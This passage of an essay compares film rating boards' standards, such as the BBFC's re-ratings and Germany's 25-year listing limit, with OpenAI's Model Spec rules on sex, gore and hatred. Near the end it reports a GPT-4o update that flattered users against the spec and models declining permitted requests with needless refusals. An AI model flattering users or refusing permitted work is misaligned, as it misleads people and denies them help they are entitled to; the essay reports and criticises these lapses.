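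The data can't support that advice, because only France and Italy, the most lenient countries in the sample, had experts. The "experts" factor therefore only separates those two countries from the other seven, whose ratings were about nine years higher on average. The factor's estimate of −8.31 mostly reflects that gap.

The regression would have given the same estimate for any other feature that France and Italy shared and the other seven countries lacked. The paper's appendix, which lists each country's rating categories, shows one such feature. France had nothing between "all ages" and 12, and Italy had nothing between "all ages" and 14, while every other country had a category at 10 or lower. These missing categories can't fully explain French leniency, since France also rated films "all ages" that its neighbours rated 15 or 16. But the regression gives no reason to prefer experts on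 the board over missing categories as the explanation.

The estimate is also much less certain than it looks. Six factors in the formula vary only by country: experts, industry representation, board size and three cultural indices. With the constant, seven numbers are fitted to nine countries, which leaves very little evidence to test them against. Yet the t-value for experts is −21.89, when anything beyond about −2 usually counts as significant. It is that large because the regression counts the 93 French ratings as 93 separate pieces of evidence about experts, although they all come from one board. Leenders and Eliashberg found the same pattern when they replaced the cultural indices with economic and demographic variables, but this check doesn't help because France and Italy were still the only countries with experts.

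Later evidence suggests that having experts on a board doesn't make its ratings much more lenient. By 2017 Swedish law required classifiers to have relevant training and experience in fields such as child psychology or sociology, and France still had experts too. Both countries rated six of the films in *Survey ICC2017*, and the average age rating was 10.3 in Sweden and 2.0 in France, counting "all ages" as 0. If experts made a board eight years more lenient, most of that gap should have disappeared. Six films are a small sample, and "expert" is a loose term, since the French commission's expert group also included representatives of families and mayors. Still, the regression is no basis for deciding who should sit on a rating board or on a body that sets defaults for AI.

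### Values, law and procedure

The reason two boards use different weights matters for refusal norms. If a board is strict about sex because people in its country object to it, its ratings are evidence about what those people would want from an assistant, but not if the strictness results from how its forms or categories work. A useful test is to imagine that the two boards exchanged rule books and procedures. Any disagreement that would disappear came from the rules, and the rest came from the people applying them.

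Olsberg SPI, KEA and KPMG's *Empirická studie o postupech klasifikace filmů* (2003), a study for the European Commission, similarly distinguishes rating "systems", such as the number of age categories and their legal status, from "standards", the principles behind the ratings. The consultants placed the ratings of 120 films from 17 European countries and the United States on a common five-step scale. Some systems differed greatly. Belgium had a single age line, at 16, so it could not separate a cartoon for toddlers from a thriller for 15-year-olds. An "all ages" rating for the thriller would not mean that Belgians thought it suitable for toddlers.

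Even one board can rate the same film differently under different rules. Iceland, Ireland and the United Kingdom had stricter rules for video than for cinemas, on the grounds that people can replay a harmful scene at home and parents find it harder to control access.

Procedure can also produce agreement. Olsberg SPI, KEA and KPMG found that Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg used their neighbours' ratings for videos. In *Survey ICC2017*, Luxembourg's ratings match the German film board's on all six films that both rated. If Luxembourg took its ratings from Germany, the match is not independent evidence of shared values.

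Some rating procedures leave no room for context. Britain's Video Standards Council, which rates games under PEGI's criteria, reported that explicit sexual language automatically results in a 16 rating. The German film board said it always decides by context. Two such boards could share the same values and still differ on how to rank a crude joke against a frank conversation about sex.

Historical explanations are harder to test. Leenders and Eliashberg suggest that Spain is lenient because people there turned against censorship after the dictatorship ended in 1975. That is plausible, but they offer no evidence that separates it from other explanations. If they are right, history changed people's values, so Spain's board would probably stay lenient even if it swapped rule books with another country's board.

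The clearest differences in values concern homosexuality. Singapore's regulator said in the survey that films should not "promote or justify a homosexual lifestyle". It restricted *Carol*, a love story about two women, to people aged 21 and over, with the advice "Homosexual Theme". Norway opened the film to all ages because it found no harmful content. Of the 26 bodies that answered, 21 said that the sexual orientation of the people in a scene did not automatically affect the rating. JIM, the Swiss body, said that a film with a gay sex scene got an 18 but would probably have got a 16 if the couple had been heterosexual.

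Singapore's written guidelines contain this rule, so exchanging rule books would remove some of the disagreement. But the regulator says it sets the guidelines according to majority opinion, which means the rule comes from people's values. It also says Singaporeans increasingly disagree about what a common standard should be, so a rating can reflect at most the majority's view.

Boards seem to differ much less over sexual violence than over whether nudity matters at all. All but one said that sexual violence affects a rating, and the exception, New Zealand's Classification Office, answered "no" to every such question because it considers context decisive. Eight boards said that nudity in a non-sexual setting, such as adults showering, automatically affects the rating, 13 said that it doesn't, and five gave qualified answers.

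Some of the remaining disagreement may be about facts. Denmark's Media Council said it had learned from panels of children that explicit images bother them more than offensive language does. Singapore's regulator said age ratings should ideally rest on studies of how children develop, but that it had not done one. Better evidence could narrow such disagreements, but only if the boards are all trying to prevent harm.

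Many disagreements arise because boards apply different tests, and these are the cases where law and values are hardest to separate. Sweden's Media Council must decide whether a film could harm children's well-being, for example by frightening or confusing them, but not whether it is suitable for them. Britain's BBFC considers both harm and suitability. The romantic comedy *The Big Sick* was open to all ages in Sweden and got a 15 in Britain for strong language and moderate sex references. The two boards could give these ratings even if they agreed completely about what the film contains and how it affects children.

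The same legal test probably explains part of why Sweden's ratings correlate very weakly with sexual content. Sweden's classifiers discussed an erection and a group sex scene in the Brazilian drama *Aquarius* and gave it an 11, while Britain gave it an 18. The Media Council reports that the few complaints it gets about sexual content often come from parents who think a rating is too low. It suspects that these parents read the rating as a judgement of suitability, when it is a judgement of harm. Norway's Media Authority describes the same confusion, and says that some parents would rather their children saw no sexual content before 15. Scandinavian parents may therefore be less relaxed about sex than the ratings suggest.

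The legal test also reflects values. Sweden bases it on children's right to information under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, and a country that cared less about that right might have chosen a different test. But Swedish ratings are judgements about harm to children, so a company that used them as a guide to what Swedes find acceptable would be misreading them.

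## How standards change over time

Boards disagree with their own past decisions as well as with each other. A company that based its refusal norms on a board's standards would therefore be copying the standards of a particular date. The best-known kind of change is ratings creep, in which a board gradually allows stronger content in the same category. Most research on it concerns American films.

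### Ratings creep in American films

In 2004 Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota of the Harvard School of Public Health compared the American board's ratings of films released from 1992 to 2003 with content records from Kids-in-Mind and Screen It, the websites for parents that Price and colleagues also used. *Movie Smoking and Youth Initiation* describes how Kids-in-Mind scores each film from 0 to 10 for sex and nudity, violence and gore, and profanity. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Study finds ‘ratings creep’*, violence increased mainly in films rated PG and PG-13, sex in PG, PG-13 and R, and profanity in PG-13 and R. Thompson and Yokota took this as a sign that the board had become more lenient.

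A longer study from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System*, supports only part of that conclusion. Researchers coded how explicit the violence and sex were in 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006. Both became more explicit after the rating system began in 1968, but the researchers found ratings creep only for violence. Violent films that would once have been rated R were increasingly rated PG-13, a category introduced in 1984, while sex became more explicit only in R films. Violence also rose significantly across a sample of 45 PG-13 films from 1988, 1997 and 2006, with no similar rise in other adult content.

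The evidence on sexual content is mixed. The board's short descriptions of PG-13 films showed an increase only in sexual content between 2000 and 2003. However, Thompson and Yokota found that the board didn't standardise these descriptions, so a change in wording may not reflect a change in the films. The Annenberg researchers looked only at hit films and could have missed a rise in sexual content in other films.

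A higher average violence score within a rating category doesn't prove that the board has moved its cut-offs. Suppose PG-13 covers films with violence scores of at least 4 and below 9. Three films that score 4, 5 and 6 have an average of 5. If studios later make three PG-13 films that score 6, 7 and 8, the average rises to 7 under the same rules. Studios have a commercial reason to do this, since a film near the top of the PG-13 range can offer more violence and still admit younger viewers.

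Now suppose the board does move the line. Three R films score 9, 11 and 13, an average of 11, and the board starts to give the mildest a PG-13. The PG-13 films now score 4, 5, 6 and 9, so their average rises from 5 to 6, and the average for the remaining R films rises to 12. Both categories look more violent, although no film has changed. The Annenberg researchers found more violence in both PG-13 and R films, but a general rise in screen violence could also produce that pattern. Their finding that some kinds of film that used to get an R were now getting a PG-13 is better evidence that the line moved.

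The film critic SDG, in *Ratings Creep?*, doubted the Harvard data for a different reason: the websites' own standards may have changed. Screen It's writers acknowledged that they had become more careful about recording religious profanity after readers raised concerns, so a later film could have a longer entry than an earlier film with the same content. SDG also gave counter-examples from the 1980s. *Adventures in Babysitting* (1987) used the f-word twice and got a PG-13, *Big* used it and got a PG, and *The Goonies* got a PG in 1985 despite a drug reference.

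This objection holds for profanity, where the scoring is known to have changed. It is much weaker for violence, where SDG identified no similar change. The bias could also run the other way, because scorers who had grown used to violence would give later films lower scores, which would hide some of the creep. The Annenberg researchers, who did their own coding, also found that violence had increased.

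The counter-examples predate the Harvard data, so they can't contradict it, but they suggest that PG became stricter about swearing and drugs after the 1980s. SDG accepted that ratings creep was probably real but argued that ratings had become stricter in some respects at the same time. For example, the American board moved Franco Zeffirelli's *Romeo and Juliet* from G to PG for a later release.

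Newer measurements are sparse. *Themes Depicted in Top-grossing Rated-R Films Released from 2012 to 2017* covers 25 films, which averaged 57.8 negative events (such as malicious swearing) per hour. The researchers found no significant trend by year (p = 0.93). But a sample of 25 films over six years could reveal only a large trend, and the study left out PG-13 films, where the earlier evidence of creep was strongest.

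### Stricter and looser in Britain

The British board, the BBFC, revises its guidelines every four to five years after consulting the public. The latest version took effect on 1 May 2024. Throughout 2023, researchers working for the BBFC consulted 12,000 people through a survey, focus groups, film screenings and viewing parties for teenagers, according to the BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences*. They used 33 feature films and about 150 clips. Austin (2024), the BBFC's chief executive, explains in *Changing with the times* that the board was particularly interested in scenes on the border between two categories.

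The results moved the guidelines in both directions:

| Stricter from 2024 | Looser from 2024 |
|---|---|
| Intense, bloody or distressing violence, in all categories | Brief or incidental cannabis use at 12A |
| Longer or more detailed sex scenes at 12A | Solvent misuse |
| Words such as "bitch" and "dick" at PG | Some sex references at 15, especially comic ones |

A single strictness score would hide most of these changes. A film with a long sex scene may now get a higher rating than in 2019, while a comedy about cannabis may get a lower one. Suicide and self-harm rose to second place among the public's concerns, behind sexual violence, but the BBFC found wide support for its existing approach and chose to keep highlighting the topic in its content advice. People can become more worried about a topic without wanting more restrictions on it, so an AI company that surveyed its users would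 need to ask both how worried they are and what restrictions they want.

Re-rated works are better evidence of drift than averages, because their content stays the same. These British examples come from the BBFC (2023), The Independent, LBC and the minutes of a BBFC meeting:

| Work | Old rating | New rating | Year of new rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Watership Down* | U | PG | 2022 |
| *Mary Poppins* | U | PG | 2024 |
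| *Star Wars: The Phantom Menace* | U | PG | 2024 |
| *A Star Is Born* (1937) | U | 12 | 2024 |
| *Frasier* (television series) | PG | 12 | 2024 |
| *The Crow* | 18 | 15 | 2024 |
| *Fight Club* | 18 | 15 | 2024 |

All five increases were for titles that had been rated U or PG, the two mildest categories, and both decreases were from 18 to 15. The BBFC seems to have become more cautious about young children and more relaxed about older teenagers. Seven titles that made the news aren't enough to establish whether increases or decreases are more common, especially since distributors decide which old works to resubmit.

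The date of a new rating doesn't show when the standard changed either. *Mary Poppins* kept its U for almost 60 years because nobody had needed a new rating under the later rules. The BBFC judges resubmitted films by its current guidelines, according to its *Meeting of the Statutory Classifiers* (2024). The film got its PG in February 2024, before the new guidelines took effect. A character twice uses a discriminatory term for a southern African people, and the guidelines then in force already said such language was unlikely to be acceptable at U unless the film clearly disapproved of it.

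The Independent attributes the lower ratings for *The Crow* and *Fight Club* to the updated guidelines, but those guidelines are stricter about violence. Most likely, the standards for a 15 rating had loosened since the 1990s by more than the 2024 revision tightened them.

Consulting the public doesn't guarantee that people will like every rating. Screen Daily reported that 56 of the 224 complaints about BBFC ratings in 2024, a quarter of the total, concerned the new rating for *Mary Poppins*. People who agree with a rating rarely write in, though, so these complaints don't show what the public as a whole thought of it.

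### From refusal to an 18

Most of these changes affect children. *Visions of Ecstasy* is more relevant to refusal norms, because the BBFC first withheld it from adults and later let them see it.

The 19-minute film *Visions of Ecstasy* includes a fantasy in which St Teresa of Avila caresses the crucified Christ and apparently has sex with him. It was submitted to the BBFC for video release in 1989. After taking legal advice, the board concluded that a prosecution for blasphemous libel might succeed. Cutting the risky material would have removed about half the film, so the board refused to classify it, according to the BBFC's account of the case, *Visions Of Ecstasy*. The director and distributor, Nigel Wingrove, appealed to the independent Video Appeals Committee, which upheld the refusal because it thought a reasonable jury would probably convict. A challenge at the European Court of Human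 Rights also failed in 1996.

Parliament abolished the offence of blasphemy in 2008. The distributor resubmitted the film, and in January 2012 the board passed it uncut at 18, with a warning about "nudity and sex involving religious images". The BBFC (2012) acknowledged that some viewers might find the film deeply offensive. But its guidelines let adults choose what to watch unless the material is illegal or harmful, so the board could no longer refuse the film for offence alone.

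The board's different decisions in 1989 and 2012 may reflect a change in the law rather than greater tolerance of blasphemy. The board must try to avoid classifying anything that breaks the criminal law, so it would have had to refuse the film in 1989 even if every member had thought adults should be free to see it. Parliament later removed the legal obstacle, but the film stayed unclassified for more than three years until its distributor resubmitted it. An AI provider that refuses a request for legal reasons should record the law in question, because otherwise the refusal can easily remain in place after the law is gone.

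Britain's BBFC has refused fewer works over time overall. It said in 2012 that it had refused nearly 1,000 works in 99 years, or about ten a year, but that it now typically refused one or two a year. Many of the refusals date from its early decades. The fall is an imprecise measure of tolerance, because distributors may also have learned what not to submit.

### Revising the rules or letting decisions expire

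Regular consultation keeps the British guidelines fairly current, but it doesn't update old ratings. The BBFC's chief executive told The Courier that the board changes a film's rating only when someone re-releases it. Even then, staff may not watch the whole film again. Under the rules described by the BBFC (2015), they first checked whether the existing certificate was issued under current guidelines and whether relevant policies had changed. ITV's *Film censors to get tougher on violence and sex* (2024) gives *Goldfinger* and *From Russia with Love* as examples of PG films that could become 12A. Both stay PG unless a re-release leads to a new rating.

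Germany instead puts a time limit on individual decisions. A federal agency, the BzKJ, lists media it considers harmful to minors. Shops can't offer listed works to minors or display them where minors can see them. A listing expires after 25 years unless the agency finds that the work still meets the conditions for listing, according to the BzKJ's *Jahresstatistik 2025* (2026).

In *Rechtliche Fragestellungen der Listenführung* (2008), Monssen-Engberding, who chaired the board that then kept the list, and Liesching, a lawyer, explain the limit. A listing restricts what people can do, so it is justified only while the work remains a danger to minors, and each generation judges that danger by its own values. A work can stop being harmful in the legal sense because of a lasting change in values or new findings on media effects. Rights holders can also apply for removal before the 25 years are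 up, and a simplified procedure is available after ten.

The Deutscher Bundestag's *Indizierungspraxis der Bundeszentrale für Kinder- und Jugendmedienschutz* (2026) contains the government's figures for 2016 to 2025:

| Type of work | Listings renewed | Listings removed early |
|---|---|---|
| Audio, mostly music | 194 | 3 |
| Printed works | 132 | 1 |
| Films | 156 | 170 |
| Games | 11 | 47 |
| Online media | 1 | 1 |
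| Total | 494 | 222 |

Ownership may explain much of the difference between games and music, so the difference does not necessarily show that Germans have become more relaxed about games but not about music. Early review mostly helps works that somebody still hopes to sell, since applications from rights holders led to 163 of the 222 early removals. A company that wants to re-release an old game has more reason to apply than the makers of an obscure record.

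The table also leaves out works that dropped off the list at 25 years. In 2025, the BzKJ removed 155 listings, only nine of them early. If the other 146 had all reached the time limit, the agency renewed 53 of 199 expiring listings, or about a quarter. This is a rough estimate because the agency doesn't publish how many of the 146 had reached the limit, but the limit seems to remove many works from the list.

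Some reviews are brief. In July 2024, three examiners unanimously renewed the 1999 listing of *Feuerblume*, a pornographic comic with detailed scenes of rape and torture. The BzKJ's *Entscheidung Nr. 16847 (V)* (2024) explains that the case was clear because the full panel of 12 had always judged comparable material to be pornographic. A new assessment would almost certainly have led to the same result. In a closer case, though, relying on past practice would defeat the purpose of an expiry date, which is to let people judge the work again.

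Monssen-Engberding and Liesching report that rights holders asked the board to remove works that courts had found criminal, after the seizure orders had expired. Monssen-Engberding closed the cases because the board had no power to overrule a court's view of the content. As with *Visions of Ecstasy*, the board couldn't act on changed values until the legal position changed.

An AI company could sensibly use both the British and German methods, because they fix different problems. Regular research into public opinion would show whether a written rule still fits what people want. With an expiry date, the company would have to re-examine a particular refusal even if users had stopped complaining about it, perhaps because they had given up asking.

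### Finding the cause of a change

Whether a company should follow a change in a board's standards depends on the cause. A change in public values is a reason to follow the board if the company wants its rules to reflect those values. New evidence about harm is a reason even if public opinion hasn't changed. Commercial pressure and gradual shifts that nobody noticed are not good reasons, although they can produce the same ratings.

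New evidence can be about viewers as well as content. The BBFC says it finally passed *The Exorcist* uncut at 18 because special effects had moved on and teenagers raised on modern media were less likely to be disturbed. That was a judgement about the film's effect and didn't require anyone to value horror more highly. The BBFC relaxed its policy on solvents in 2024 because the public thought the old policy too cautious and the expert advice the BBFC then sought supported a change.

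The rise in PG-13 violence has several possible causes. Research cited in *The association between the rise of gun violence in popular US primetime television dramas* found that parents accept gun use in films for children over 14 if the violence seems justified and the film leaves out its upsetting effects. This suggests that the ratings may reflect parents' values. But Thompson and Yokota found that PG-13 and R films earned significantly more if violence was the only reason given for their rating, so an industry-run board had a commercial reason to be lenient. *Have LEGO Products Become More Violent?* raises the possibility that raters become desensitised as media grow more violent. None of the American studies of ratings creep can separate these explanations, because they measure films and ratings but not public opinion at each date.

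Commercial pressure can also change the content of films while the board's standards stay the same. In the decade from 1989, 43% of the films in Britain's annual top tens had a rating of 15 or above, according to Televisual's *Gap widens between box office success and critical acclaim*. Since 2016 the top tens have consisted largely of films with milder ratings. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) attributes this to the public's growing preference for films that all ages can see. Such a market rewards studios for fitting films into lower rating categories.

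To separate the causes, a board would need a fixed set of scenes that staff and members of the public rate again every few years, without seeing the earlier ratings. The results would point to different explanations:

| Cause | What the repeated ratings and other records would show |
|---|---|
| Changed values | The public rates the same scenes differently, and the board follows |
| New evidence | A dated study or expert opinion comes before the change, which affects only the content it covers |
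| Commercial pressure | The board becomes more lenient where a lower rating is worth most, but the public doesn't |
| Unnoticed slippage | Staff rate the old scenes differently, although the guidelines and public opinion are the same |

These patterns can overlap. If staff and public both grow used to violence, the result will look like a change in values, and may be one. High public agreement with current ratings can't show whether values changed or people just grew used to violence. According to the BBFC, 92% of viewers in the consultation for its 2014 guidelines agreed with the ratings of films they had recently seen. That makes a large gap between board and public unlikely at that date, but the standards of both could still have shifted in the same direction.

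The BBFC already publishes part of the record such a test would need. Its *Research* page lists studies going back to 2002, on topics from discriminatory language to sexual violence. It keeps the minutes of its senior rating discussions online for only two years but supplies older ones on request.

An AI company could keep a fuller record more cheaply by sending the same set of requests to every new model, counting the refusals, and comparing any change with the written rules then in force. If refusals of violent fiction doubled while the rules stayed the same, the company would know that training had changed the norm without anyone deciding to change it. To find out whether the new norm was better, the company would still have to ask people to judge the same requests and replies, as the BBFC does with its clips.

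## What AI companies' rules say about sensitive topics

The BBFC revises its guidelines every four or five years, whereas between May 2024 and October 2026 OpenAI published at least eight versions of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, gives dates for the first three versions, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists four more before the latest revision on 29 October 2026. A deployer who checked the rules a year ago may be relying on outdated ones.

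Other companies publish similar documents. Microsoft released one in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers around the world have started to write such documents with little independent guidance. OpenAI's version is convenient to compare with a rating board's guidelines because it gives each rule a level of authority, which determines who can change it.

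The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec set out detailed rules on sex, gore and hatred (OpenAI, 2025). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. The 2025 rules are therefore a reasonable guide to the present ones, although OpenAI may have changed individual rules.

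### What OpenAI bans outright

The Model Spec directs OpenAI's models, while the company's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, bind the people who use them. The policies forbid using the models for threats and harassment, for promoting suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, for sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content, for illicit goods and services, or for real-money gambling. People who break these rules can lose access.

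Most of these bans apply to people's actions, while rating boards judge what a work depicts. Writing a thriller about a blackmailer, for example, doesn't threaten anyone. *Balatro*, a card game that PEGI once rated 18, involves no real money, so the gambling ban would not stop a developer from using OpenAI's models to write its code.

The ban on "sexual violence" is harder to interpret, because the phrase could cover both a novel with a rape scene and help committing an assault. Boards separate these cases by context. The BBFC refuses pornography that depicts non-consensual activity, but nearly all the bodies in *Survey ICC2017* counted sexual violence as a factor in a film's rating, so they do rate films that contain it.

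OpenAI and the boards agree most closely about children. OpenAI bans all sexualisation of people under 18, including in AI-generated material, and Australia's code refuses classification to offensive depictions of children.

The list in OpenAI's usage policies doesn't ban horror, gore, swearing or consensual sex scenes written for adults. If ChatGPT declines to write a sex scene for an adult, the reason must be in the Model Spec or the model's training. The usage policies let people appeal if they think OpenAI has enforced a policy wrongly, which helps someone who has lost an account. It isn't clear that a user could also get a second opinion on one declined scene this way, the way Paramount got one for *Gladiator II*.

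### Who can change each rule

The Model Spec has five levels of authority. OpenAI sets the root rules, which are fixed, and the system rules, which it can vary between products or groups of users, for example by age. Deployers' instructions rank third and users' fourth.

Guidelines have the lowest authority, and users can override them implicitly. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. Users can override a user-level default, such as the one against insulting people, only with an explicit request. OpenAI says it makes as many instructions as possible guidelines to avoid being paternalistic.

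These were the main rules on sensitive topics in October 2025:

| Topic | Rule | Level | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | Avoid it | Guideline | Deployers and users, even by implication |
| Insults aimed at a person | No gratuitous abuse | User | Deployers and users, if they ask explicitly |
| Erotica and extreme gore | Only in suitable contexts, such as science, news or art | System | OpenAI |
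| Hateful content about protected groups | Only for criticism, analysis or education | Root | Nobody, in any conversation |
| Praise of violent extremism | Only factual or critical discussion | Root | Nobody, in any conversation |
| Illicit behaviour | No instructions or encouragement | Root | Nobody, in any conversation |

A rule's level determines who can change it, not how much it forbids. The ban on hateful content is fixed, but it still lets the model quote antisemitic propaganda and explain why it is harmful. The rule on illicit behaviour would stop the model from helping someone sell drugs, but it does not necessarily rule out a frank account of what a drug feels like, which is not an instruction and may not be an encouragement.

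Even so, the weighting in the table seems to differ from the boards'. The BBFC gave *Mary Poppins* a PG for discriminatory language, so children can see it. OpenAI's rule on hateful content allows critical, analytical and educational uses but, unlike its rule on erotica and gore, doesn't mention art. Under that wording, a novelist who wants convincing dialogue for a racist character is in a weaker position than one who wants a description of a severed head, and deployers can't change that.

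### The novelist's clown scene

The levels also limit what a deployer can do for the novelist who wants a killer clown to skin a man's face. Suppose a company runs a writing tool for horror authors and tells the model to include as much gore as the author likes. Under the Model Spec, the model should work out its answer in three steps:

1. It collects every instruction that might apply, from the Spec, OpenAI's system messages, the deployer and the user.
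2. It gives each instruction the level of the place it came from.
3. It discards any instruction that conflicts with a higher level, or that a later message at the same level replaces.

The system-level rule against extreme gore outranks the deployer's permission, so the model should ignore the permission if the two conflict. They don't conflict if the rule's exception for artistic contexts applies. A horror novel seems to qualify, and in that case the deployer's instruction helps mainly by showing the model that the context is artistic.

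But one of OpenAI's examples makes the exception look narrower. A user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the approved reply leaves out explicit detail, even though a story is surely artistic too. Perhaps OpenAI wants to separate serious fiction from titillation, much as Australia's Board weighs artistic merit. But the model has to decide from a one-line request, whereas the Board can watch the finished film.

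A rating board would call the approved reply a cut version, and for someone who wanted an explicit scene it is still a partial refusal. OpenAI has favoured this kind of answer since September 2025, when it replaced its guidance on refusals with "safe completion", which aims to give as much help as the rules allow.

A separate OpenAI rule lets users have a model translate, summarise or correct sensitive text they supply, provided that it adds no new forbidden material. OpenAI reasons that rewording a text does little to increase the harm that someone who already has it could do. An assistant that wouldn't write the novelist's explicit train scene should therefore be willing to translate such a scene from German or fix its grammar.

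Some providers rely less on rules of this kind. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. Rating bodies are similarly split between automatic criteria and judgement by context. A deployer can look up a rule in advance, but a model with good judgement may handle unusual cases better. OpenAI has moved some way towards judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover.

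### One category for teenagers

OpenAI added separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025. The model should decline to take part in sexualised or violent immersive roleplay with them, or to help them with substance misuse, dangerous activities or attempts to conceal harm. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified which kinds of relationship a model may act out or encourage with teenagers.

Rating boards divide these years much more finely. PEGI lets a 16-year-old play games it considers unsuitable for a 13-year-old, and Britain has an age line at 15. Most of the disagreement between boards is about where such lines should go. A single group for ages 13 to 17 avoids that question, but it treats a 17-year-old by default much like someone who has just left primary school. The principles do tell the model to "meet teens where they are", which leaves it some room to distinguish between them.

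The usage policies don't settle the matter either. They prohibit exposing minors to "age-inappropriate content", with graphic sexual and violent material as examples. That works for graphic material, but the boards disagree about what else is inappropriate at a given age. Sweden let people of all ages see *The Big Sick* and Britain rated it 15, so an assistant that relied on the word "age-inappropriate" would have no way to choose between the two ratings.

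### What can vary by country

OpenAI has promised that in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, localisation will never override any principle above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 revision left this promise and the others grouped with it unchanged.

Under this promise, few of the rules in the table above can vary with national taste. ChatGPT could swear less readily in one country than in another, because a guideline covers swearing. Its rules on erotica, gore, insults and hatred must be the same everywhere unless a law requires otherwise.

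The promise also makes it hard for OpenAI to be stricter in one country. Suppose ChatGPT followed the standard that Singapore's regulator applied to *Carol* and declined to write a non-explicit love story about two women for a 19-year-old there. The request breaks no rule in the Model Spec, and a local preference about films would not be a good enough reason to refuse it. The duty to follow applicable instructions is itself a root rule, and OpenAI treats needless refusals as violations of that duty. In one of its examples, the model would be wrong to refuse to write a classified ad for a flatmate that excludes parents.

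A local law might be a reason for a root rule. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 version of OpenAI's rules puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws" as a reason for such rules. OpenAI says it will be open about significant changes it makes because of local law, especially where they affect human rights. This sharply separates countries that merely disapprove of some kind of content from countries that have legislated against AI systems producing it. A country that has only film guidelines usually belongs to the first group.

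Some fixed rules can still produce different answers in different places because they refer to the law. Cannabis is legal in Canada and illegal in Singapore, so what counts as help with "illicit" behaviour depends on where the user is. The October 2025 rule on erotica also mentioned "illegal" sexual activities. If taken literally, the rule would apply differently to a love scene between two men in a country that criminalises homosexuality, though OpenAI presumably doesn't want that.

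Deployers have more freedom, since OpenAI encourages them to follow its promise about localisation but doesn't require it. A Norwegian company could tell the model to leave out all violence, and a Singaporean one could tell it to leave out all sex, roughly matching their national boards' concerns. For erotica, deployers can adapt the model to stricter local standards but not looser ones.

### Whose social norms?

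The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec adds a default on following social norms. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) places this default under the value of care, which includes "following relevant social and professional norms". The first draft, which OpenAI presented in *Introducing the Model Spec* in May 2024, already had respect for social norms and applicable law as an objective.

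The word "relevant" leaves unclear whose norms apply. If a writer in Singapore is drafting a romance in English for a Norwegian publisher, the relevant norms could be those of the writer's country, the readers' country or the genre, and these conflict. The boards' records can't resolve this, since each board judges works for its own public.

The new default fits best with the promise about localisation if norms only fill gaps in the user's instructions. When a writer hasn't said how explicit a romance should be, the model can consider what is usual for that kind of book and audience. Once the writer has specified this, the model should follow the instruction within the limits of the higher rules. If the default did more than this, ChatGPT could apply national standards under another name, and the promise would mean little.

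Other parts of the revision support this reading. Under a new section, the model should use past conversations and memories to understand what a person wants. According to Mowshowitz's summary, it also shouldn't overgeneralise from them or let them override the details of a request. A user's history is better evidence of their taste than their nationality is, especially as Norway's Media Authority found that some parents were less relaxed about sexual content than its ratings suggest. OpenAI also warns that a model risks paternalism if it "privately decides" what someone really wants, and toning down a scene because of the user's country would be close to that.

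### Erotica from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's treatment of erotica shows that a provider's rules can shift over time and that changes can stall. After the first Model Spec appeared in May 2024, many users and deployers told OpenAI they wanted a "grown-up mode". In February 2025 the company loosened its approach to difficult subjects in general. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* endorsed "intellectual freedom", the idea that people should be able to use AI to explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions".

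A change in September 2025 made it easier for OpenAI to fit an adult mode into its rules. The February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) called its fixed rules "platform-level" and gave them the same authority as system rules. OpenAI then renamed them root rules and ranked them above system rules, which let it keep some bans permanent while varying others by product or by the user's age. The rule against erotica was one of those that could vary, so OpenAI could lift it for adults without changing the rules on hatred or extremism.

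In October 2025 OpenAI announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The Model Spec it published on October 27 still barred the model from writing erotica outside suitable contexts. In a note beside the rule, the company said it was exploring how to allow erotica and gore "in age-appropriate contexts" while continuing to prohibit sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. OpenAI shelved adult mode in March 2026.

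OpenAI's plan would have moved explicit fiction from something close to a rating board's compulsory cut to the equivalent of an 18 rating. The BBFC made a larger change with *Visions of Ecstasy*, which it first refused to classify and later passed uncut for adults. But the BBFC could leave age checks to shops. OpenAI would have had to decide both what was suitable for adults and which users were adults, and mistaking a child for an adult could expose the child to the material.

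OpenAI also has motives that a public board lacks. One stated goal of the October 2025 Model Spec was to protect the company from "legal and reputational harm". OpenAI may therefore decline to offer erotica without having concluded that erotica harms adults. Companies are entitled to decide what they sell, but a refusal meant to protect the company is weak evidence of what the public finds acceptable. Other providers have little reason to copy it as if it were a finding about harm.

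### When models depart from the rules

OpenAI still admits that its models do not fully follow the Model Spec, Constantin reports.

Some departures come from training. *SpecEval* gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o too eager to flatter and agree with users, although the Model Spec ruled this out. Refusal norms could shift in the same way.

According to OpenAI's release notes, the company withdrew a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI had intended only to improve the length of the model's replies. It doesn't specify in the notes what material was flagged or how large the increase was. The increase could mean that the model had become more likely to produce forbidden content, but longer replies also give a monitoring system more text to flag.

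In March 2026, OpenAI apparently moved the other way, saying that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats that can interrupt a conversation. If some of those dead ends were refusals, the earlier version was declining requests that OpenAI wanted it to answer. The company gave no rates, so it's unclear from the note how often this happened or whether the requests involved sex, drugs or violence.

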